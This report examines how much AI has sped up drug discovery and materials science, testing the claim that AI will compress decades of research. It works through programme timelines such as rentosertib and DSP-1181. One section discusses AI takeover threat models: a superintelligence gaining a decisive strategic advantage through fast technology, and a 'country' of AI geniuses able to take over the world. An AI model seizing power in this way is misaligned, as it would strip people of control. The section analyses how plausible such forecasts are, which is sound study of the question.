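# How much AI has sped up experimental science so far: drug candidates, autonomous laboratories and computed materials

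## The claim that AI will compress decades of research, and how to test it

Drug companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that a medicine should act on, and to design compounds that act on it. Some chemists and materials scientists use self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out. Others use machine learning to compute the structure and stability of millions of crystals that nobody has yet made. Much of the appeal of AI is that it could save time. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and costs about $2.6 billion, according to *Trained Immunity*, a guide to drug development for one branch of immunology.

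Some people expect AI to go beyond speeding up occasional steps in research and compress many years of progress into far fewer. This report calls that the compression claim. Versions of the claim differ in what has to go faster, which affects what evidence is relevant to each.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that "powerful AI" could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, and so deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct people and laboratory equipment, and can run as millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

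The 5 to 10 years start only once such a system exists. In 2024 Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away. The drug programmes and laboratories of the early 2020s used much weaker tools, so a modest speedup in them does not refute the forecast. They can still show which stages of research better software speeds up.

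Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. There is perhaps one a year, usually a tool for measuring or intervening in living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries depend more on ingenuity than on laboratory time, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and often years after they first became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a gene editor. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

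Amodei estimates a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because experiments take time and many depend on the results of earlier ones. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal studies take months, and human studies take years. A major project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

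Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about a year from end to end could be normal for drugs that work very well. But the vaccines were an unusually favorable case. Their makers could draw on years of earlier work on mRNA and related coronaviruses, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and the virus was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked.

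In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty replies to Amodei with examples of how slow laboratory work is. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine part of molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Like Amodei, McCarty expects AI to accelerate biology, and he thinks experiments themselves can get faster, for example by using a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes instead of the usual laboratory species, which takes 20. But he thinks biologists need quicker experiments and better data before an AI system could do what Amodei describes, while Amodei expects the AI system to invent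 many of the quicker experiments.

### The stronger version in arguments about takeover

Arguments that AI might seize power often rely on the stronger claim that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than the best humans in every field, could go from a scientific principle to a decisive technology in months or a few years, before anyone can respond. The usual term for the result, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

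William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a comparable pace in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development "into years or months", and they think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. To illustrate this, they imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, so at that speed the two events would be around 200 days apart. That interval fits the kind of schedule a takeover argument depends on, but it is only the historical interval divided by ten, not an estimate of how fast anyone could have built the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium.

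*The Adolescence of Technology* makes nearly the same argument. Amodei imagines a "country" of 50 million AI geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He judges that it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and lists research on physical technologies as one of the means. But the factor of ten applies to thinking, and the question at issue is how far it carries over to building and testing things.

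A field can produce ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each takes as long as before, if ten times as many teams work in parallel. Amodei's forecast for biology relies heavily on this kind of parallel work. A takeover using a new weapon, however, depends on one project finishing early, and extra teams shorten a project only where its steps can run at the same time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's first reply to the objection about slow experiments is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could supply a century's worth of it even if medicine stood still. This answers the objection for the overall rate of discovery, but not for someone who needs a particular device that only physical experiments can perfect. Their other replies do apply to single projects. With so much thinking available, they argue, AI researchers could plan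 each experiment with extreme care, extract more from existing data, and often replace physical experiments with simulations. They name materials science as one field where this could happen, so the record of computed crystals partly tests their argument.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would require. In their model of technological growth, ideas become harder to find as research goes on, and researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, so total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold or more over the decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they round this up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten, which gives 10,000-fold. Forethought estimates that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year or more on current trends, against about 4% a year for human researchers. Even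 in the conservative scenario, total effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

That last factor of ten is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If a project has to wait three years for the outcome of a trial, a ten-thousandfold increase in thinking does not shorten the wait. The two authors grant that human drug trials are hard to speed up, and they expect less dramatic progress in drug development than in mathematics. As an example of what specialised AI has already done, they cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, in some ways the equivalent of millions of researcher-years of experiments. AlphaFold sped up one step enormously, but how much sooner a medicine arrives as a result depends on all the other steps.

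### The stages of a project

A drug project begins with a target, a molecule that plays a part in the disease. Researchers validate it by gathering evidence that acting on it would help patients. Finding and validating a target can take many years, often in university laboratories and before any company has opened a project. Researchers then look for hits, small molecules shown to bind to the target. They commonly do this by screening, which means testing a library of compounds against the target. No library comes close to including every possible compound. *Machine learning for RNA-targeting drug design* (2025) puts the number of drug-like molecules with up to 30 atoms between 10^20 and 10^24, which makes searching by computer appealing.

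In the next stage, called hit-to-lead, chemists modify the hits until they bind far more tightly and selectively. The improved compounds are called leads. During lead optimisation, chemists work on everything else a medicine needs, such as a practical way to make it, delivery to the right part of the body and tolerable side effects, without losing the binding. The team then picks one compound as the preclinical candidate.

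The candidate goes through the safety studies that regulators require before human testing, many of them in animals. If the regulator accepts the results and the trial plan, human trials begin. Phase I trials examine safety and dose. Phase II trials look for early signs of benefit in patients and determine the dose for Phase III, which tests for benefit in larger groups. The company then submits all its data and waits for approval. It can stop at any of these points, and most projects do stop before approval.

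*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Paul, Mytelka, Lindborg and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gave a typical duration for each stage of drug development as part of a model of the industry. Later writers have used its figures widely. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives more recent figures for the stages of human testing, covering drugs approved in 2011–2020.

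| Stage | Years, Paul and colleagues | Years, 2011–2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* |
|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1.0 | – |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 | – |
| Lead optimisation | 2.0 | – |
| Preclinical safety studies | 1.0 | – |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Submission and approval | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Total | 13.5 | 10.5 (from Phase I) |

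In the older figures, 5.5 of the 13.5 years come before the first human dose. The table leaves out the time spent finding and validating the target. Estimates of the early stages also vary. *Tracking 20 Years of Compound-to-Target Output from Literature and Patents* puts the time from hit to candidate at about 5.5 years, while Paul and colleagues estimate 3.5. Any calculated speedup would therefore depend heavily on which estimate is used.

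No regulator defines the stages of a materials project, and the boundaries between them are looser. Researchers often start by proposing a crystal and calculating whether it would break down into other known or computed compounds at absolute zero. If it would not, the crystal counts as predicted stable, though it may not be possible to make. The next stage is synthesis, in which researchers look for the ingredients, temperature and heating time that will produce the crystal. They then identify what they have made, usually from the pattern that X-rays form when they scatter off the powder. After that, they can measure the property they wanted, such as how well the material conducts ions. Scale-up means going from grams to tonnes at an affordable price. The final product, such as a battery or a turbine blade, has to keep working for years.

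The later stages can be long even when the earlier ones go well. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported in 1980 that lithium cobalt oxide made a good battery electrode, but Sony didn't put the first commercial lithium-ion battery on sale until 1991. A perfect prediction method in 1980 would have shortened those eleven years only if it had also helped with the rest of the battery.

### From one stage to the whole project

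The link between a faster stage and a faster project is simple to derive. Suppose a project used to take a total time T, and one stage took a share f of it. That stage lasted fT and everything else lasted (1 − f)T. Now AI makes the stage s times faster, so that it lasts fT/s, and the rest stays as it was. The new total is (1 − f)T + fT/s. The whole-project speedup is the old total divided by the new one, and T cancels:

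whole-project speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

Suppose a company takes 20 months to develop an outdoor paint. Its chemists spend 5 months on the formula, painted panels stand in the weather for 12 months, and the factory needs 3 months to prepare production. If AI makes the work on the formula ten times faster, f is 5/20, or 0.25, and s is 10. The project then takes 15.5 months, a whole-project speedup of 1.29. If AI found the formula instantly, the project would still take 15 months, a speedup of 1.33. Halving only the time in the weather would help more, cutting the project to 14 months, a speedup of 1.43.

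The whole-project speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. A tenfold speedup is therefore impossible if the stages that AI leaves unchanged took more than a tenth of the original time. When several stages change, every stage's share of the original time is divided by its own speedup, and the whole-project speedup is 1 divided by the sum of the results.

The speedup formula applies to projects that go through each stage once, in order. Real projects often repeat stages. If the first paint peels and the chemists have to start again, two rounds of developing the formula and testing it in the weather, plus the 3 months in the factory, take 37 months. Software that picked the right formula the first time would cut this to 20 months, a speedup of 1.85, without making any stage faster. Part of Amodei's optimism rests on this effect, since better models of what happens in the human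 body would mean fewer rounds of trials. Developing ten paints at once would raise the company's output tenfold, but each paint would still take 20 months.

### What a good test needs

A reported time saving is useful evidence on the compression claim if the timed period has a defined start and end, the comparison is fair, all attempts are counted, and the result holds up when checked.

The start and end points matter because "discovery" has no fixed boundaries. Suppose a company announces that it went from start to preclinical candidate in 18 months. That is 3.7 times as fast as the 5.5 years in *Tracking 20 Years of Compound-to-Target Output from Literature and Patents*, but 1.7 times as fast as the median of 29.9 months for the discovery stage in *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022), which uses the commercial database Cortellis. Neither comparison means much until the company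 says whether it counted from the choice of the target, the first hit or the first compound its chemists made.

A comparator is the duration or result without AI that is used to calculate how much AI saved. It is fair if AI is the main difference between the two sides. Staffing alone can produce a large gap. Yu (2012), in *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*, modelled discovery projects at a drug company assuming that progress is proportional to staff, so half a team needs two years for a stage that a full team finishes in one. A start-up that puts all its staff on one programme may beat a large company's average for that reason alone. Differences in when the work was done or how difficult the target was can mislead in the same way. In the fairest comparison, the same laboratory does the same task with and without AI. Industry averages are much easier to find, but they mix easy projects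 with hard ones.

Successful projects also tend to be quicker than failed ones. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* reports that drugs spent a median of 11.8 months in a stage when they advanced to the next one and 22.2 months when they failed. A company that published only the durations of its successes would therefore look fast even if it used no AI. A fair measure of speed also includes abandoned programmes and syntheses that failed to produce the intended material.

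Faster research helps little if the results are wrong. A compound that reaches its first human dose in half the usual time but doesn't help patients has not brought a medicine any closer, though the company may have learned of the failure sooner. Similarly, finding a "new" crystal quickly achieves little if it turns out to be a known one. For drugs, correctness is also by far the slowest requirement to check. At the pace Paul and colleagues described, a preclinical candidate from the start of 2024 would finish Phase III in mid-2031 and reach the market in 2033.

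## Single drug programmes, from target to first human dose

A drug programme usually first appears in public records when human testing begins, because companies list their trials in registries. Most earlier work is private. When a company reports how quickly it reached a preclinical candidate, it is often the only source for the start date, and it decides what counts as the start.

Two programmes are the standard examples of fast drug discovery with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target of its lung drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. Exscientia designed DSP-1181, a psychiatric drug, for a receptor that pharmacologists already knew well.

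### Rentosertib: choosing the target

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which the lungs become scarred for unknown reasons. Without treatment, half of patients die within two to three years. The compound appears in older documents as ISM001-055 or INS018_055. It has gone much further than most AI-discovered drugs, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a Phase III trial in July 2026.

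The fullest account of the early work is *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), by Insilico scientists and academic collaborators. The team began with PandaOmics, Insilico's software for ranking genes by their promise as drug targets. It combined molecular measurements from the tissue of IPF patients, networks of known interactions between genes, and the text of research papers, grant applications and trial records. The team restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group to them. They also filtered for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could act on the protein, and a kinase called TNIK ranked first.

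The team tested the ranking method by training it on data from before a cut-off date and checking whether it picked targets that drug companies took up later. A high rank is only a suggestion, so the laboratory still had to test the targets. According to Kahn (2021), in *Startup says A.I. helped it find treatment for rare lung disease*, Insilico tested 20 targets in experiments, of which five worked well and one of those looked particularly promising.

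Insilico has sometimes overstated how new TNIK was as a target. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Kahn that nobody had ever mentioned it in the context of fibrosis. Ren and colleagues claim only that nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF, and they cite earlier research linking it to several of the signalling pathways that drive fibrosis. As Insilico's scientists acknowledge in *AI Meets IPF*, cancer researchers had also worked on TNIK for years. They had published crystal structures of the protein with two different inhibitors attached. So the AI connected a fairly well-studied protein to a new disease, and the chemists could start from a detailed picture of the site they wanted to block.

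### Rentosertib: from target to candidate

Insilico designed the molecule with a second program, Chemistry42, which runs 30 generative models in parallel. Each model proposes chemical structures, and the models share their scores so that all can improve on the best proposals. The team aimed at the pocket where TNIK holds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate group. Blocking this pocket is a well-established way to stop a kinase, but many kinases have similar pockets, so the team also looked for molecules that reached into a less common cavity behind the ATP pocket. Chemists picked proposals that looked new, practical to make and suitable as medicines, then made and tested them.

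Computing probably took up little of the programme's time. NVIDIA, whose processors run Chemistry42, reports in *Quicker Cures* that the software can design new compounds within days. Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) reports that the company's software took 21 days to design a molecule for another well-known target, DDR1, in a 2019 demonstration. That is about 4% of the 18 months Insilico gives for getting from target search to candidate. Even several rounds of design at that pace would leave most of the 18 months for other work.

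Much of that other work was chemistry. The first compounds blocked TNIK at very low concentrations but would have made poor medicines, because liver preparations broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs from the body, and they barely dissolved in water. Ren and colleagues describe a lead optimisation stage that fixed these problems and produced rentosertib. When the team tested rentosertib against 430 kinases, it inhibited TNIK more strongly than any other kinase.

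Accounts differ on how many compounds this took. The usual figure is about 80, and NVIDIA says all of them were designed and synthesised. But according to Kahn's February 2021 report, the software produced a ranked list of 80 molecules and Insilico made nearly 50. The company may have made more later, or later accounts may have counted designs as compounds made. Zhavoronkov estimated that a traditional company might have to make about 50 times as many, or roughly 2,500.

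Better software can reduce how often a team has to repeat biological tests, but it does not make lungs scar or heal faster. In the 2024 paper, tests on lung cells from patients took eight or nine days from seeding the cells to reading the result. In the main mouse experiment, the researchers scarred the animals' lungs with a chemical, treated the mice for two weeks and measured their breathing on day 21. Before choosing the candidate, Insilico also gave mice repeated doses for 14 days in a preliminary safety study. The company could run some of the work in parallel because it used several contractors. WuXi AppTec supplied the compound, and other firms carried out the animal studies.

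The mouse results were good, though less impressive than early publicity suggested. The two higher doses reduced the scarred area of the lungs by more than 75%. Kahn reported a significant improvement in lung function over nintedanib, an approved IPF drug, but in the experiment Ren and colleagues published, rentosertib and nintedanib improved breathing by about the same amount.

### Rentosertib: from candidate to first human dose

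Insilico chose the candidate in December 2020 and announced it in February 2021. It then ran the required safety studies. The company says in its *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* that it also tested the compound in animal models of lung, kidney and skin fibrosis after choosing it. Some of the evidence in the 2024 paper may therefore date from after the 18 months.

Eight healthy volunteers in Australia took part in the first human trial. Clinical Trials Finder's copy of the registry entry, *A Single Microdose Study to Evaluate the Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055*, gives a start date of 22 November 2021, and Insilico announced the first doses eight days later. The volunteers received 100 micrograms into a vein, a hundredth of the lowest dose in the Phase I trial that followed. A microdose shows how the body absorbs and clears a compound, and regulators generally accept less animal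 safety data for a microdose trial than for a normal Phase I trial. Insilico says it had already finished the full set of safety studies.

The Phase I trial opened in New Zealand in February 2022 with 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico's claim of "under 30 months" covers the time to the start of this trial rather than to the microdose. This implies that the search for a target began no earlier than late August 2019. The intervals in the table start from that date, so a later start would shorten each of them by the same amount.

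| Event | Date | Months since start |
|---|---|---|
| Target search begins | Late August 2019 at the earliest | 0 |
| Insilico chooses the candidate | December 2020 | About 16 |
| Insilico announces the candidate | February 2021 | 18 |
| First human dose (microdose) | November 2021 | 27 |
| Phase I begins | February 2022 | 30 |

The company's 18 months therefore seem to end with the announcement, although the company chose the candidate about two months earlier. Insilico Medicine's *AI-discovered Novel Antifibrotic Drug Goes First-in-Human* (2021) also describes the path to the first human trial as taking under two years. That figure does not fit, because the same article puts the work up to the candidate at just under 18 months, and at least nine more months passed before the first dose.

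Insilico saved most of the time before it chose the candidate. Paul and colleagues allowed 4.5 years from target to candidate, and Insilico took 16 to 18 months, which is 3.0 to 3.4 times as fast. They allowed one year for preclinical safety studies, and rentosertib's first human dose came 11 months after Insilico chose the candidate, only 1.1 times as fast. From start to first human dose, Insilico took 27 months against 5.5 years, or 2.4 times as fast. Insilico's total includes the search for a target, which Paul and colleagues left out, so in this respect the comparison somewhat understates Insilico's speedup.

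The stage after a candidate is chosen takes up 18% of the time to first human dose in Paul and colleagues' figures, but about 40% in rentosertib's timeline. Even if Insilico had found the candidate instantly, this stage would still have taken most of a year.

Insilico says that conventional programmes take three to six years to reach a candidate, which would make its own 18-month programme two to four times as fast. Yet in the same article it describes the achievement as "several orders of magnitude faster and cheaper", and even two orders of magnitude would be a factor of a hundred. The 18 months also exclude the time spent building the software. Zhavoronkov founded the company in 2014, and it began to explore generative models for drug discovery in 2015. Excluding that time is reasonable when estimating how long the next project will take, but it matters when estimating how soon a new AI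 method will lead to a drug.

### DSP-1181: a known receptor

Exscientia, based in Oxford, developed DSP-1181 with the Japanese drug company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. On 30 January 2020, the companies announced the start of a Phase I trial in Japan, in a statement reproduced in the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate Begins Clinical Study* (2020). They said exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years. DSP-1181 was reportedly the first drug designed with AI to enter a clinical trial.

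The project started with a known target. DSP-1181 activates the serotonin 5-HT1A receptor, and the anxiety drug buspirone, which acts on the same receptor, has been on the market since the 1980s. Sumitomo also had long experience with that family of receptors, which both Exscientia's chief executive and Sumitomo's head of research partly credited for the project's speed. The 12 months therefore include less of the drug discovery process than rentosertib's 18.

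Descriptions of what the AI did vary. *A new paradigm for drug development* (Burki, 2020) says it searched chemical libraries for the most relevant compounds. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* (Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generated 350 candidate compounds, which chemists then made and tested. Searching a library is a different task from inventing new molecules, so a time saving in one may not carry over to the other.

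Exscientia may have saved time by needing fewer compounds, rather than by making and testing them faster. CMS's *World First as AI-designed Drug Starts Clinical Trials*, a commentary by a law firm, compares Exscientia's 350 compounds in one year with a usual 2,500 in five years. If those round figures are roughly right, Exscientia averaged about 29 compounds a month, compared with 42 for a conventional project, but needed only a seventh as many in total. Rentosertib fits the same pattern, with 50 to 80 compounds in up to 18 months.

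The time saved comes from needing fewer rounds of synthesis and testing. This saving is limited because even a perfect design needs one round.

Sumitomo and Exscientia's statement applies the 12 months only to exploratory research, which comes before the safety studies, but CPHI Online's *OCD drug candidate created by AI ready for clinical trials* (2020) applies them to the whole route to Phase I. If the safety studies took the one year that Paul and colleagues allowed, the project took about two years to reach its first human dose. This is only an estimate, because the companies' statement doesn't give the date the project began or the date they chose the candidate. The drug's development ended in 2022, before Phase II.

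### Later programmes and their starting points

Exscientia soon had two more molecules in or near trials. EXS-21546, a cancer drug that acts through the immune system, followed early in 2021. In May, Exscientia (2021) announced that Sumitomo would begin a Phase I trial of DSP-0038 for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. These dates show that DSP-1181 was not a one-off, but calculating how long each project took would also require its start date. DSP-0038 activates the same serotonin receptor as DSP-1181 while blocking a second one, so the partners could reuse some of what they had learned, and a faster second project would not necessarily mean that the software had improved.

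In February 2022 Insilico said that it had selected a candidate against QPCTL, a target in cancer immunotherapy, less than 40 days after announcing a collaboration with the Chinese company Fosun. That would be more than 13 times as fast as rentosertib, but the count starts with the announcement, and a company can work on a target long before it announces a partner. A single mouse experiment like the one for rentosertib would take up half of the 40 days, not including the time needed to make the compounds. Insilico probably did a good part of the work before the deal.

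A project can also save time by starting with an existing drug. In February 2020 BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The United States regulator authorised it for emergency use that November. Sharma and colleagues contrast these nine months with the 10 to 15 years that a new drug normally takes, but caution that the interval is not representative of new compounds. Baricitinib had its first human dose years before BenevolentAI identified it, and regulators were moving unusually fast because of the pandemic. Recursion, another AI drug company, was also looking for new uses for other companies' drugs in early 2022, according to AI Time Journal's *Major Milestone Reached*. Finding new uses for old drugs may be one of the quickest ways for AI to help patients, but it skips the stages that the other programmes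 had to go through.

### Isomorphic Labs: five years without a first human dose

Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also leads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his DeepMind colleague John Jumper. The company has raised $7.7 billion in three funding rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

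Isomorphic Labs has pushed back its forecast for a first trial. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. He also said the company was working to cut drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). That July, the company's president, Colin Murdoch, said it was still preparing for human trials, according to Nolan (2025), in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported the change but gave no reason for it.

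On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, which Hassabis said would help in "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". A week later, WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026), a Dutch report on a new partnership with the drug company Merck, reported that the first test in people was still to come.

In the autumn of 2026, Max Jaderberg, the company's president, published a review of its first five years. According to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), a Chinese press report on the review, the company's design engine searches a space of about 10^60 possible molecules and produces promising designs within days, a job that used to take years. Laboratory tests reportedly confirmed the quality of the molecules. If these claims are right, the company has made design much faster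 but has still not reached a first human dose.

This doesn't make Isomorphic slow, since five years is still less than the 5.5 that Paul and colleagues allowed from target to first human dose, and the company had to build its models and hire its chemists before any programme could get far. Insilico took about seven years from its founding to its first human dose. Isomorphic also says it works on problems that have stalled other researchers for decades, and hard targets may take longer. The delay is better evidence that even well-informed forecasts can be too optimistic. Hassabis knew the company's programmes better than almost anyone, and in January 2025 he thought the first trial might be less than a year away, but it had still not begun nearly two years later.

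The table brings together the programmes that set out to create a new molecule. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Start event | Candidate | First human dose | Compounds made | What AI did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Target search, 2019 | December 2020, announced February 2021 | November 2021 | Nearly 50 or about 80 | Ranked targets and designed molecules | Insilico Medicine, Kahn, NVIDIA |
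| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Exploratory research on a known receptor, undated | Less than 12 months after the start | Phase I start announced January 2020 | 350 | Searched for or designed molecules | University of Dundee, Sharma and colleagues |
| EXS-21546 (Exscientia) | – | – | Trial announced early 2021 | – | Helped create the molecule | Exscientia |
| DSP-0038 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | – | – | Phase I plan announced May 2021 | – | Helped create the molecule | Exscientia |
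| QPCTL inhibitor (Insilico and Fosun) | Announcement of the partnership, early 2022 | Less than 40 days later | – | – | Designed the molecule | Insilico Medicine |
| First programmes of Isomorphic Labs | Company founded, 2021 | – | None by late November 2026 | – | Designs molecules | Isomorphic Labs, WATTBA |

### What a single programme can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a programme can reach its first human dose quickly, and rentosertib comes close to being such a case. A trial registry confirms when human testing began, and a scientific journal has published the steps in detail. The start date comes only from Insilico, but even if the search for a target began a year earlier than the company says, the programme would have taken 39 months to reach its first human dose, still well under the 66 months in Paul and colleagues' figures.

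The case is much weaker evidence of how often such delays happen, because companies publicise their fast programmes and have little reason to publicise slow ones. Isomorphic's delay is public mainly because Hassabis gave dates on stage at Davos.

It is even harder to say how much of the speed came from AI. Insilico had published structures of its target, contractors to share the laboratory work and a strong commercial reason to demonstrate its software quickly. Exscientia was working on a familiar receptor with a partner that knew it well. Any of these could have shortened a programme without AI. The low compound counts are better evidence that the software helped, because it was built to choose which molecules to make. But an experienced team with a good crystal structure might also have needed fewer compounds than usual, and nobody repeated either programme without the software to compare.

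Companies also set their own standard for what counts as a preclinical candidate. A company that chooses its candidate early, on thin evidence, will report a quick discovery but may have to do the missing work afterwards. The time to first human dose is harder to shorten in this way, because a regulator or ethics committee has to approve the trial. For rentosertib it was 27 months, compared with the 18 months in the headlines.

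## Company-wide and industry-wide records of discovery time

Rentosertib may have been a lucky project. An average over many programmes is better evidence of how much time AI usually saves, if it includes the slow ones. Such averages are rare because researchers must infer start dates from public documents or rely on figures that companies choose to release.

### Dates inferred from public documents

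In March 2022 a group of management consultants published an early attempt to infer the dates. They picked 24 companies whose discovery strategy centred on AI and could reconstruct the pipelines of 20 for 2010 to 2021. For a smaller selection of programmes, some of them partnerships with large drug companies, they estimated durations from the dates of patents, scientific publications and press announcements. Several programmes completed all discovery and preclinical work in under four years. The consultants compared this with five to six years for the industry historically, which makes those programmes at least 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast.

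The consultants, whose employer advises large drug companies and paid for the research, warned that discovery times are very hard to measure from public data. Companies tend to file patents once they have compounds worth protecting, and they announce partnerships when they sign them, so a discovery time counted from either date will often be too short.

The AI companies were also very young. Most had existed for less than ten years, and their combined pipeline was growing by about 36% a year, so many of their programmes had started only recently. Of the programmes that began in 2018, only the quick ones could have finished by 2021. One that needed six years was still under way and had no total duration to report. For this reason, the first programmes to finish in any young industry will look fast, with or without AI. Correcting for this would require counting the programmes that had already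 passed four years without finishing.

The consultants also counted programmes in progress. The 20 AI companies had disclosed about 160 discovery and preclinical programmes, roughly half as many as the 20 largest drug companies had of their own. That is a lot for such young companies, though the consultants acknowledged that AI companies may over-report their early programmes and large companies may under-report theirs. The count is also weak evidence of speed, because a company that takes twice as long over each project will have twice as many open at any time as a faster company that starts the same number each year.

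### Insilico's 22 candidates

Insilico knows when its own projects began, so it doesn't have to estimate their start dates. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* reports timings the company released for the candidates it chose between 2021 and 2024. They took about 13 months on average, and Insilico made about 70 compounds for each. The times ranged from nine months, for the QPCTL inhibitor it developed with Fosun, to 18 months for rentosertib. A compound for inflammatory bowel disease took 12 months.

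Rentosertib was therefore slow by Insilico's standards, which is good evidence against the idea that it was a fluke.

The QPCTL inhibitor took nine months, which also confirms that most of the work came before the partnership with Fosun. Counting only the time after the announcement, less than 40 days, would make the project look nearly seven times as fast as it was.

Insilico's 13-month average covers only projects that produced a candidate, so it excludes time spent on projects abandoned before that point. If the company abandons a tenth of its projects, including that time would raise the average only slightly, but if it abandons half, the time per candidate is much longer than 13 months.

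The company's reported success rate does little to fill this gap. According to Fierce Biotech, Insilico says that 100% of its candidates advanced to the required safety studies, except those it stopped voluntarily for strategic reasons. But almost every decision to stop at that point is voluntary, because the company has not yet asked a regulator for permission to test the compound in people. A company could also describe a compound as strategically unattractive partly because its early results were disappointing. With those cases excluded, the rate was almost certain to be 100%. It also covers only entry into the safety studies, which a compound can still fail. When Insilico released the figures, regulators had cleared ten of its molecules for human trials, though some of the others were probably too recent to have got that far.

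Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in its annual results that it had named 28 candidates by late March 2026, six of them since the start of 2025. By August, Insilico Medicine counted 33, of which 13 had clearance for human trials. It had named candidates at a rate of 5.5 a year from 2021 to 2024 and at about the same rate over the next 15 months, so five more in roughly five months is a marked increase. But a company can name candidates faster by running more projects at once, and the reported time per project has not fallen. The August statement gives an "average" of 12 to 18 months and 60 to 200 compounds per programme.

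Those ranges are vaguer than the earlier averages of 13 months and 70 compounds, and they may not be new measurements. Insilico Medicine used the same ranges in a statement that covered only 2021 to 2024 and counted 20 candidates rather than 22. The newer projects could be somewhat faster or slower than the old ones without changing the published figures. Still, Insilico upgraded its target-finding and molecule-design software during 2025, and would have had good reason to announce a large drop in the time per candidate.

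Its baseline for traditional discovery has also changed. It was three to six years in the statement about 20 candidates and 2.5 to 4 years in the August statement. An average of 13 months is 2.8 to 5.5 times as fast as the older baseline and 2.3 to 3.7 times as fast as the newer one.

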